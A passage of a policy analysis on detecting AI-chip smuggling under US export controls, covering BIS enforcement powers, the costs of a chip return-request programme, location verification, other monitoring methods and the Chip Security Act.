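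One lost chip would probably not meet that standard, but several missing chips, or a substitute chip with a transferred serial number, might. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can seek renewals of up to 180 days each, or up to a year if there is a pattern of repeated or continuing violations.

BIS can act on weaker evidence by putting a company on its Unverified List. The current rule, eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, covers companies that BIS cannot find, that cannot show what happened to their goods, or whose government prevents a check. A listed company can no longer receive goods under licence exceptions. Before any shipment that needs no licence, it must sign a statement declaring the end use and agreeing to cooperate with checks on goods from the past five years.

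The rule applies when BIS cannot complete an "end-use check", and it gives pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications as examples. BIS could argue that a return request is another kind of end-use check, but adding return requests to the rule would be safer.

The regulation sets no deadline for listing a company, but in October 2022 BIS adopted a timetable for cases where a foreign government prevents a check. The law firm Akin Gump describes it in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. After 60 days without a check, BIS begins moving the company onto the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which has heavier restrictions. A smuggler could buy chips through a shell company and close it well within those four months, so BIS would need a faster timetable for return requests.

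The threat of listing seems to have had some effect in China. Grunewald and Aird cite leaked diplomatic cables showing that only 35 per cent of US visits there between 2005 and 2007 took place within the agreed 60 days. In December 2022, two months after announcing the new policy, BIS removed 26 Chinese companies from the Unverified List and moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. Chinese companies still had a lot of US trade to lose, while Russia was already under heavy sanctions.

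Officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote if they see a significant risk to US security or foreign policy, without having to prove diversion. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, on 23 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the department cited a risk of diversion in the rule and did not state that any had occurred. Suppliers now need a licence to sell Megaspeed anything covered by the export rules, and BIS will normally refuse.

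Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it on site with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to the timeline in AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). The listing came 17 months after the inspection.

BIS has quicker ways to stop further sales. It can send a particular supplier an "is informed" notice, which Akin Gump describes as a way to require a licence for dealing with a named customer. BIS can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. Notices to Nvidia and the main server builders could stop most direct sales, though a reseller that had not received one could still sell to the customer. BIS can also suspend or revoke existing licences under eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*.

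### What a criminal case would need

A missing chip alone would not be enough for a conviction. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that the Justice Department takes cases with evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct. Prosecutors would have to show who moved the chip and that this person knew moving it was illegal.

In recent cases, that evidence has come mainly from paperwork and payments. In Operation Gatekeeper, which involved at least $160 million worth of chips, smugglers allegedly replaced the manufacturer's branding and described the chips as "adapters". One defendant who pleaded guilty had received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China.

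Another case involved ALX Solutions, a California company formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips ALX allegedly exported. Prosecutors cited the company's failed BIS end-use check in Singapore, as well as false product classifications, customers with no apparent ability to use the chips, and payments from companies not listed as recipients of the chips.

A return request could help investigators narrow down when a chip disappeared. If the chip passed inspection in March and was missing in September, they could search six months of shipping and bank records instead of several years. A fake chip would be stronger evidence than a missing one, because it is hard to move a serial number by accident. Sending a fake could itself be a crime. In the Super Micro case, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiracy to obstruct justice, among other counts.

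Inspectors would have to keep any chip they suspect is fake, along with its packaging and a record of everyone who had handled it. This conflicts with CNAS's promise to return chips within a day or two. BIS should state in the licence or sales contract that it can hold a suspect chip, since its officials normally have no power to seize property abroad.

Even with good evidence, a case against someone abroad can take years and may fail for lack of an extradition treaty. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies without extradition, though it may have trouble collecting from a company with no assets in the United States.

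### What one failure could cost

Random requests can't deter someone from diverting a single chip unless the penalty is very large. If 1 in 2,000 chips is requested each year, and 80 per cent of requests for diverted chips expose the diversion, the chance of exposure within a year is 1 in 2,500. An owner who could earn $10,000 by diverting the chip would be deterred only if they expected to lose more than $25 million when caught. The maximum civil fine for one violation is the greater of a few hundred thousand dollars and twice the value of the transaction, so deterrence depends on what else the owner would lose.

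Suppose a large cloud company owns 24,000 chips and diverts 240 of them, earning $2.4 million. It would have about a 9 per cent chance of being caught within a year, so it would lose money on average if it expected being caught to cost more than about $26 million. That threshold is less than 3 per cent of the price of all its chips, at $40,000 each. Six months without new chips could easily cost the company more than that, especially if customers left for a competitor.

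But the company may doubt that BIS would impose such a ban over one missing chip. A ban would also hurt its honest customers and suppliers. Megaspeed, for example, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). BIS could make the threat more believable by announcing in advance the penalty for each kind of failure, such as a pause in new licences after two failures in a second request.

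Smugglers can abandon a shell company once they have sold its chips, and Grunewald and Aird warn that officials can take years to uncover a shell's illegal activity. The penalty therefore has to reach people and companies that will still be in business. BIS can extend a temporary denial order to related persons, and the November listing covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries as well as the parent company. BIS could also investigate a distributor if several of its customers failed inspection. Grunewald and Aird suggest cutting off distributors found to have supplied smugglers, which would give a distributor with a valuable Nvidia contract a strong reason to check its buyers. BIS could limit a new company to a small first order until it had answered a request.

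### A foreign owner's right to object

A foreign owner can challenge these measures, but often only after they take effect. It can appeal a temporary denial order at any time to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision. A senior Commerce official then has five working days to decide. The order stays in force during the appeal, which could be expensive for a cloud company waiting for a shipment.

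*Revisions to the Unverified List* (Federal Register, 2022) explains that the committee in charge of the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A company can also be listed because its government blocked a check. This is unfair to an honest owner whose government has forbidden it to send in a chip. But if BIS always accepted that excuse, a government could protect smugglers by forbidding them to send in their chips.

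BIS could reduce the unfairness by telling owners why a chip failed, giving them the inspection photographs, and then letting an independent laboratory re-examine disputed chips. Owners should have a few days to explain an isolated failure before BIS restricts their purchases. If a company has no working address or is missing several chips, BIS would have a stronger reason to restrict its purchases before hearing the appeal.

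### When BIS cannot follow up

With too few investigators, BIS might be unable to pursue many of the failures it found. If inspectors expose 80 per cent of the diverted chips they request, the front company that has diverted 6,400 chips has a 92 per cent chance of at least one exposed failure within a year. If BIS investigates only one failure in ten, chosen at random, the chance that it investigates the company falls to 23 per cent.

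BIS would have the same 23 per cent chance if it made a tenth as many requests and investigated every failure. That would spare owners nine-tenths of the removals and save BIS most of the inspections, so BIS should not make more requests than it can follow up.

BIS could also shift some of the work to owners who fail by holding any new licence until they explain the failure or pass a second request. In the example with 54 failures, about 50 honest owners would face a delay, so BIS would need to process their replies quickly. A shell company that never replied would get no more licences in that name, even if BIS had nobody free to investigate it.

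## What the programme would cost

CNAS published the only budget for a return programme, in October 2023. It comes to about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff. Most of the cost is keeping trained people at 30 offices, so BIS would save little by requesting fewer chips for inspection.

### The 2023 budget

CNAS planned for 33 employees, with three in a central office and one in each of 30 US Commercial Service offices. Each employee would cost $300,000 a year, roughly twice the average BIS salary in 2022, to allow for office space and other overheads. Each office would have two cameras and two scanners and replace them every five years. One camera and one scanner would together cost $10,000. The 100 replacement chips would cost $40,000 each and also last five years.

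| Yearly cost | 500 inspections | 5,000 inspections | 30,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 staff | $9.9 million | $9.9 million | $9.9 million |
| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million | $0.12 million | $0.12 million |
| 100 replacement chips | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Inspections, at $200 each | $0.1 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Total | $10.92 million | $11.82 million | $16.82 million |
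| Total per inspection | about $21,800 | about $2,400 | about $560 |

CNAS gives the first two totals. The third applies the same unit costs to the 30,000 inspections a year that the programme's offices are meant to be able to handle. CNAS quotes $10 million to $12 million for a programme of that capacity, but this range is accurate only up to about 5,900 inspections a year.

The replacement stock would also be too small for 30,000 inspections. Covering half of each draw, as CNAS intended, would take about 577 chips and raise the total to $20.6 million.

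With 500 inspections, 99 per cent of the budget goes on fixed costs, which BIS would have to pay even if it inspected no chips. If each inspection takes ten minutes, an office employee costing $300,000 would spend less than three hours a year on inspections.

The $200 per inspection is hard to reconstruct. CNAS lists $50 to ship the owner's chip, $50 to ship a replacement and $50 for staff time, which makes $150. The other $50 may be for sending the owner's chip back. If BIS also pays to return the replacement, the cost is $250.

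CNAS checked its total against a BIS programme that polices imports of foreign communications technology. That programme was expected to cost $37.6 million a year with 114 new positions, or about $330,000 per position. At that rate, 33 employees would cost $10.9 million, almost exactly the CNAS total. This supports the cost per employee but does not show whether 33 employees are enough. The estimate of $10 million to $12 million in Grunewald and Aird is not independent support, since they credit it to Fist.

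The budget has no separate line for building the registry, examining chips in a laboratory or investigating failures. If 2 per cent of 2,500 requests failed and each failure took one employee a month to investigate, BIS would need about four more people, at a cost of $1.25 million a year.

Spreading purchases over five years understates the first year's cost. BIS would have to buy all 100 chips and all the cameras and scanners at the start, for $4.6 million. Salaries and 500 inspections would bring the first-year total to about $14.6 million, excluding the registry.

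### The same programme in 2026

CNAS assumed that about a million controlled chips were abroad. There are now several times as many, though nobody has published a count. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If chips were distributed in the same way as computing power, the remaining 18 per cent would be about 3.6 million chips in other countries.

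Shares of computing power are only a rough guide to numbers of chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives China about 18 per cent of the chips, because China relies more on weaker chips. Some chips abroad are also too weak to be controlled, but companies have kept buying throughout 2026, and a registry would include the H200s licensed for China. Five million is a reasonable working figure for the controlled chips now abroad.

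At 1 request per 2,000 chips, BIS would make 2,500 requests a year. At CNAS's unit costs, the programme would cost $11.3 million, only $0.4 million more than for a million chips. Further growth would add little, since doubling the stock abroad to 10 million chips would raise the cost by $0.5 million a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, and the number of chips grows more slowly because newer ones are more powerful.

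Chip prices also have little effect on the programme's cost. Replacing CNAS's figure of $40,000 per chip with $34,000, which Epoch AI gives as the H100's release price, would save BIS $120,000 a year. A price of $80,000 would add $800,000 a year.

Hardware too large for a small parcel would cost more to inspect. A loan tray for a GB200 rack holds four Blackwell chips, so at $40,000 a chip it would cost at least $160,000. A hundred trays would cost $16 million, or $3.2 million a year over five years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that the price of a chip does not cover the rest of the server, so even this estimate is too low. CNAS also did not budget for travel, which BIS would have to pay for if it sent inspectors to the racks instead.

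The offices would also cost more than CNAS allowed for. Reading a module electronically requires a compatible server, which costs far more than a camera and a plug-in scanner. Avellar and Grunewald say that diplomatic posts would need dedicated secure storage, standard intake procedures and trained staff. They call this "a meaningful administrative investment" but do not estimate its cost.

Longer examinations would not require more inspectors, but parcels may still arrive while an office's only inspector is on holiday or ill. A second inspector at every office would add $9 million a year.

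The table below shows what happens when three of CNAS's inputs change. The new figures are illustrations, not estimates from any published source:

- BIS makes 2,500 requests a year.
- Each inspection costs $1,000. This covers four insured shipments at $150 each, $200 for customs and packaging, and $200 for damage, on the assumption that BIS has to replace one $40,000 chip in every 200.
- Each office costs an extra $150,000 a year. Of this, $60,000 pays for test servers that cost $300,000 and last five years, and $90,000 pays for secure storage and training.

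| Yearly cost, in millions | CNAS unit costs, 30 offices, 2,500 requests | New unit costs, 30 offices, 2,500 requests | New unit costs, 30 offices, 500 requests | New unit costs, 3 offices, 2,500 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $9.9 | $9.9 | $9.9 | $1.8 |
| Equipment, storage and training | $0.12 | $4.62 | $4.62 | $0.46 |
| Replacement chips | $0.8 | $0.8 | $0.8 | $0.8 |
| Inspections | $0.5 | $2.5 | $0.5 | $2.5 |
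| Total | $11.3 | $17.8 | $15.8 | $5.6 |

The worldwide programme would cost $17.8 million a year, or $3.60 for each chip in the registry. The total is about 4 per cent of the $450 million that the administration has requested for BIS. Staff costs are probably the largest uncertainty. CNAS started from average BIS salaries, but the government often has to pay for housing and moving when it posts an American abroad. If each employee cost $400,000 instead of $300,000, the total would rise by $3.3 million.

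### Fewer offices or fewer requests

In this illustration, cutting the requests from 2,500 to 500 saves $2 million. Keeping all 2,500 requests but running three offices instead of 30 saves $12.3 million. Likewise, in CNAS's original figures, closing three offices would save slightly more than cancelling 4,500 inspections.

Avellar and Grunewald would start with one office each in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. With one inspector per office, each would handle about 830 chips a year, which is within the 1,000 that CNAS thought possible and would give them plenty of practice. Adding a second inspector to each office would cost $0.9 million, a tenth of the cost of doing the same in every office worldwide.

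BIS could also detect smaller losses by concentrating its requests in the three countries. Suppose, for illustration, that they had a million controlled chips between them. Then 2,500 requests a year would cover 1 chip in 400, and BIS would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip within six months if about 1,800 were missing, compared with 10,000 under the 1 in 2,000 rule. But honest owners in those countries would receive five times as many requests as under that rule.

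Inspecting chips in only three countries would save money, but it would detect nothing elsewhere. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* describes a mismatch in server trade of about $3.2 billion for 2024 and 2025. At $40,000 a chip, that is at most 80,000 chips, less than a fifth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in those two years. Malaysia's real share may be larger, because some smugglers would have declared the servers as something else, but the trade data alone can't show that three countries account for most of the smuggling.

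BIS could keep all 30 offices more cheaply by borrowing Commercial Service staff. If one employee at each office spent a tenth of the year on inspections, CNAS's budget for 500 inspections would fall from $10.9 million to about $2.8 million. But those employees would have to set aside other work whenever a chip arrived.

### Costs to exporters

Grunewald and Aird estimate that reporting would take one full-time employee per exporting company. If each employee cost $150,000 a year, 20 chip designers, server builders and large distributors would spend a total of $3 million a year. The estimate fits small resellers less well. If 500 resellers each filed 100 reports a year, and each report took the 15 minutes that the government once estimated for the old computer rule, the work would take 12,500 hours a year and cost about $0.9 million at $75 an hour. Companies with poor records would spend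 more, especially in the first year, when they would have to trace old sales.

Some of this work is now compulsory in the five countries under the November licence rule, where exporters, re-exporters and local sellers must report exempt sales, according to Morrison Foerster. Adding serial numbers to these reports should cost less than setting up a new reporting system, which is another reason to begin there.

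Grunewald and Aird also argued in 2023 that exporters would gain from a registry. If BIS learned of smuggling early, it could ask companies to check their customers more carefully before it imposed licence requirements on more countries. For a company that now needs a licence for most of its sales in Malaysia, it would be worth hiring one employee to handle reports if that removed the requirement. But BIS has not offered to lift licence requirements in exchange for reporting, and a registry could just as easily produce evidence for more restrictions.

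The government might also ask exporters to pay for the programme itself. Even at $17.8 million a year, a small charge on each chip sold would cover it. But the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS from charging for processing licence applications, so Congress would probably have to provide the money or change the law.

### Costs to chip owners

CNAS's figure of $200 per inspection does not include the owner's labour or lost computing time. Stopping an eight-chip server for two four-hour swaps would lose 64 chip-hours, worth about $190 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Two technicians working through both swaps at $75 an hour each would add $1,200, bringing the owner's total to about $1,400. If the owner had no spare and the server stood idle for a week, the total would be about $5,200. Removing a single plug-in card would cost much less.

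If a fifth of the 2,500 requests went to owners without spares, the programme would cost owners about $5.4 million a year in total. That is more than ten times what BIS would spend on all 2,500 inspections at $200 each. Lending chips to more owners would reduce the cost to owners, as would letting them finish a computing job before they remove a chip.

Limiting the number of requests is more worthwhile when owners' costs are counted. Cutting requests from 2,500 to 500 would save BIS $2 million, but it would save BIS and the owners together about $6.3 million. The combined saving is still only about half of what BIS would save by running three offices instead of 30.

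### A pilot for under $1 million

CNAS thought BIS could run a pilot for less than $1 million. BIS would build the registry, pick chips from it at random, and use some of its existing on-site checks to find them. CNAS expected the registry to be the main expense.

The price is low because BIS already pays the inspectors. It carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across all kinds of controlled products, nine-tenths of them after shipment. Using 100 of these checks for AI chips would mean 100 fewer checks on other products. CNAS's three central employees would cost $900,000 a year, so the $1 million would pay for them for little more than a year. The registry would have to be simple, or existing staff would have to run it.

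Such a pilot would test the registry but not the postal system. At the illustrative prices above, a postal pilot in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand would cost about $4 million in its first year: $1.8 million for six staff, $1.2 million to equip and run the offices, $0.8 million for 20 loan chips, and $0.25 million for 250 inspections. BIS would learn what shipping and insurance actually cost, how long examinations take, and how often honest owners fail. It could then decide whether to open the other 27 offices.

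## Comparison with other ways of finding diverted chips

Return requests would compete for funding with methods that don't require taking servers apart. The main one is location verification, which can check every connected chip several times a day, while BIS would request only 1 in 2,000 chips a year. The main weakness of location verification is that a smuggler can disconnect a chip.

### Measuring distance by delay

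In location verification, a trusted server called a "landmark" sends the chip an attestation request over the internet and times the signed reply. The delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of at most 100 km. If a chip answers a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a round trip over fibre would take at least 25 milliseconds. Slow routers, or the time the chip takes to compute its signature, can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

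Several landmarks together can narrow down where a chip is. Fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), and a network concentrated around high-risk countries could be smaller. GPS would work less well, because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and smugglers can fake them.

The method can easily distinguish Malaysia from southern China, but places on either side of a border are harder to tell apart. Nanning, in China, is only about 330 km from Hanoi, so a chip in either city could respond to a Hanoi landmark in 4 milliseconds. BIS would need extra landmarks near such borders.

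AI chips already have the hardware to exchange these messages, so Nvidia would mainly have to write new firmware. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For 500 landmarks, that is $5,000 to $25,000 each a year. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a much lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. At $5,000 per landmark a year, that would cover fewer than 67 landmarks for three years, so the lower estimate probably assumes a small network or cheaper servers.

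Even at $12.5 million a year, location verification would cost only $2.50 for each of the roughly 5 million controlled chips abroad. The illustrative return programme would cost $3.60 for each of those chips and examine only 2,500 of them a year. Location verification is also less intrusive. Burga told AI Frontiers that it gives a rough position and reveals nothing about the customer's work.

### Silent chips and faked distances

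A chip can answer a landmark only when it is switched on and connected, so the system cannot locate chips on a lorry or in a warehouse. The Super Micro defendants allegedly had servers repacked and sent on to China without installing them in Southeast Asia, so landmarks could not have tracked those servers on the way. But if BIS had required every new chip to answer from its declared address within, say, 60 days, thousands of missing replies would have given it reason to investigate.

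A smuggled chip's new owner in China can block the landmark's messages and keep using the chip. BIS would therefore have to make inquiries whenever a chip fails to respond, and would need a registry to know whom to ask. Some honest owners also keep their machines off the internet for security, so their chips would not respond either.

A smuggler who lets the chip respond can delay the reply, for instance by sending it along a roundabout route. This enlarges the area where the chip might be, possibly to the whole world, which would itself look suspicious. Making a chip seem nearer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could do it with "dark fibre", a private optical link that avoids the detours of the ordinary internet. If a reply from Shenzhen normally takes 50 milliseconds, a private link that takes 26 milliseconds would make the chip seem about half as far away. BIS could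 prevent this by calculating distance from the speed of light instead of from typical internet speeds.

An attacker could also take control of a landmark and falsify its timings, or extract a chip's secret key. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is inside the chip and very difficult to remove. But if someone did extract it, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in China, and the delay would match that of a chip in Malaysia. A return request could expose this because the owner would have to produce the chip itself.

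### Whether Nvidia can do it

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". The software can track chips for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

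The requirement should make it harder for a cloud company to divert chips unnoticed. It would do little about a shell company that buys through a reseller and never installs the software. BIS would also depend on information from a company that profits from the sales.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*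 (2026).

Foster's account is second-hand and he supports the bill, but other evidence makes it believable. He is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

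Nvidia can therefore probably tell which country a cooperative customer's chips are in. But no one has publicly tested whether the method works on a large scale against owners who try to defeat it. The association can fairly call it "untested" in that sense, though "infeasible" looks much too strong.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that attackers who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could locate chips in sensitive government systems or disable them. Return requests also create a risk of tampering, but only for the chips that owners send in, whereas a firmware flaw could affect every chip of the same model.

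### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification on controlled chips. The House version defined the required mechanism more loosely and allowed a physical one.

The bill is now in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. At a Senate hearing the week before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

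Physical inspection would count as a way to comply under the text that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lets the Commerce Department choose from these mechanisms:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic assurances from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
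- location verification using landmarks
- any other mechanism, or combination, that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Negotiators may have changed the wording since June, but on 4 December Faisal still described a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

Return requests could fall under the last option. But the bill requires a mechanism for every exported chip, and requesting 1 chip in 2,000 provides very little information about any particular chip. Commerce could more easily justify return requests if they were combined with other mechanisms.

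Another clause may be more useful because it would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". That would give BIS a clearer legal basis than its present general powers for ordering an owner to send in a chip. Commerce could also record every exported chip's location and end user, and demand the necessary information from companies that design, sell, distribute or guard the chips. This record would be the registry that return requests need. Commerce would not have to create it, but Rehman argues that the bill should require this. The bill also excludes chips inside the United States, so it would not help BIS find chips that smugglers bought there as domestic customers.

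Under the June text, Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to propose, and a year to issue a final rule. If the bill became law in December 2026, the rule might not be issued until December 2027. The original version allowed 180 days, according to Rehman. Commerce could waive the requirements if it decided they burdened US competitiveness too much, among other conditions.

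Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the bill would allow remote shutdown. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies to critics that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The June text is weaker. It says that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or any tracking feature that needs hardware changes, but it does not prohibit them.

The defence package contains two other export bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would leave the H200 under case-by-case licensing. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip could not connect unless its owner had a licence to operate it.

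### Cameras, documents and customer checks

Fixed cameras could monitor a data centre between visits. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to monitor nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that can prove their identity with a stored certificate and that film one another. If someone covered one camera, another would record it. Laser scanners could also create an invisible boundary around the racks, so that someone using AI to fake the video would also have to fake the scanners' data.

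Cameras can show that nobody has moved a rack, but they cannot identify the processors inside it, so a technician could swap a module during what looked like an ordinary repair. Sites without fixed cameras could use live video calls instead. Either method should cost less than sending inspectors.

Document tracing follows a random sample of chips through contracts, waybills, warehouse receipts and the buyer's own records. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already trace goods this way. For many exports, BIS also receives an electronic filing that it can compare with the exporter's documents, and software could do much of the reading. Good records can show who last handled a missing chip, whereas a physical inspection would show only that the chip is missing. But smugglers can forge documents, and foreign resellers often refuse to share the records needed to trace a chip further. Avellar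 and Grunewald therefore consider tracing most useful for checking direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries.

Customer screening happens before a chip leaves the seller. Exporters already collect basic information about a buyer. In high-risk cases, they could also identify the buyer's ultimate owners and directors and use software to search corporate records for links to restricted companies. This might prevent a diversion that a return request would find only afterwards. However, a new shell company with an unknown director can pass, and screening cannot show what happens after the sale. BIS could audit the exporters' checks and compare them with shipment records to find unscreened customers.

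Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing each cloud customer uses to find data centres that rent lawful chips to forbidden customers. The auditor would estimate this use by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their average utilisation and the time the customer used them. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second would perform about 10^24 operations. A customer could hide a large project by dividing it among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. The proposal became more relevant when BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026.

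### Trackers, informants and private auditors

Hidden trackers work best during transport, when location verification can't locate the chips. Agents hide a tracker in a suspicious shipment and follow it. They may find the warehouse, the intermediaries and the final buyer. But they have to suspect the shipment in advance and get access to it, and some smugglers already search for trackers. The tracker also becomes useless if its battery runs out or someone leaves it behind with the packaging. Most of the cost is probably agents' time.

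Companies could instead track shipments openly. Six firms that specialise in tracking sensitive goods signed a letter supporting the Chip Security Act, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These firms would probably gain business from the Act.

Informants, encouraged by rewards, could reveal chips that never entered a registry. A large smuggling scheme needs brokers, drivers, technicians and accountants, any of whom might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would create a programme to reward people who report export violations.

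The reward depends on the government collecting a fine. For the Malaysian broker who helped to buy $120 million worth of H100s, a maximum civil fine of twice the transaction value would be $240 million, and 10 per cent of that would be $24 million. If BIS could fine only a shell company with no assets, the informant might get nothing. Rewards should therefore work best against distributors and cloud companies that have enough assets to pay a fine. They don't burden honest owners unless a false tip leads to an investigation, but the government can't use tips to estimate how common smuggling is, because informants don't report a random sample of it.

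Accredited private auditors could staff inspections, using many of the methods already described, and could visit far more sites than BIS can. Grunewald's estimate of 70 inspections a month for every million chips would mean 4,200 a year for 5 million chips. If each inspection cost $5,000, they would cost $21 million a year in total, which exporters or owners could pay. To keep auditors independent of their clients, BIS could assign them itself and recheck some of their work, for example through return requests.

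The costs in the following table are annual unless it says otherwise. Most of the methods have no published budget.

| Method | What it reveals | When it is blind | How smugglers evade it | Burden on owners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return requests | Whether an owner can produce a particular chip, and its condition | Chip not in registry or not drawn | Fetch the chip or send a copy | Remove and post a chip | About $11–18 million, plus owners' costs |
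| Location verification | Rough location of a running chip | Chip in transit, off or disconnected | Disconnect the chip, steal its key or falsify timings | Very low | Under $1 million once for firmware; $2.5–12.5 million for landmarks |
| Remote video | What is in the racks and whether it moves | Anything off camera or inside a module | Stage or fake the video | Cameras or staff time | Less than on-site checks |
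| Document tracing | Who bought, shipped and received a chip | Unrecorded resales | Forge documents | Low | Mostly staff and software |
| Customer screening | Suspicious owners or links before a sale | After the sale | Use a clean shell company | Disclose ownership | Paid mainly by exporters |
| Hidden trackers | A shipment's route | Shipments nobody suspects | Find and remove the tracker | None if the shipment is lawful | Mostly agents' time |
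| Informant rewards | People and methods behind a scheme | When nobody talks | Limit who knows, or pay for silence | None without a false tip | A share of fines, plus staff |
| Private auditors | Depends on the method they use | Sites they don't visit | Deceive or influence the auditor | Visits and access to records | About $21 million in the example above |

### How the IAPS ratings were made

Avellar and Grunewald give their highest effectiveness rating to three of the ten methods they assess: on-site checks, return requests and location verification. They rate both kinds of video inspection, customer screening, audits of that screening and audits of cloud use as medium. They rate document tracing and comparing a buyer's stated use with its line of business as low. Of the three top-rated methods, they call location verification "not invasive", return requests "relatively invasive" and on-site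 checks "invasive".

The researchers imagined three kinds of adversary: well-funded groups with state links, companies that buy through shells or intermediaries, and brokers set up to supply forbidden users. A method gets a high rating if all three would find it difficult to evade, a medium rating if a sophisticated adversary could find a way round it, and a low rating if one adversary with moderate resources could defeat it. The ratings exclude cost, which the researchers considered, without a formal model, when they chose the ten methods.

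By these definitions, the high rating for return requests seems generous, because a state-backed smuggler could probably fly a chip back before the deadline and the published procedure does not require attestation. A high rating would be easier to defend if the procedure required immediate proof of the chip's location and attestation on arrival. On-site checks and location verification also have known weaknesses, so all three ratings probably assume that the inspectors are well prepared.

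In the text of their executive summary, Avellar and Grunewald recommend location signals as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They leave out return requests, although these appear in the summary table, and do not explain why. One possible reason is that they favour methods that use private companies and existing technology without many more government staff, whereas return requests need a new registry and trained people at US posts. But on-site checks also take a lot of staff time and are still among the leading options, so the omission is weak evidence against return requests.

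### Using return requests to check the signals

Location verification and return requests could work well together. BIS would use location signals to watch most chips. It would use return requests to check the rest, as well as a sample of the chips that appear to be in the right place.

Suppose the registry contains 5 million chips, of which 3.5 million regularly answer landmarks. The other 1.5 million are silent because they are too old, disconnected or in storage. BIS makes 2,500 requests a year, with 2,000 for silent chips and 500 for chips that answer. If inspectors expose every diverted chip they request, the results over six months would be:

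| Group | Requests in six months | Diverted chips needed for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 million chips, drawn equally | 1,250 | About 9,200 |
| 1.5 million silent chips | 1,000 | About 3,450 |
| 3.5 million answering chips | 250 | About 32,000 |

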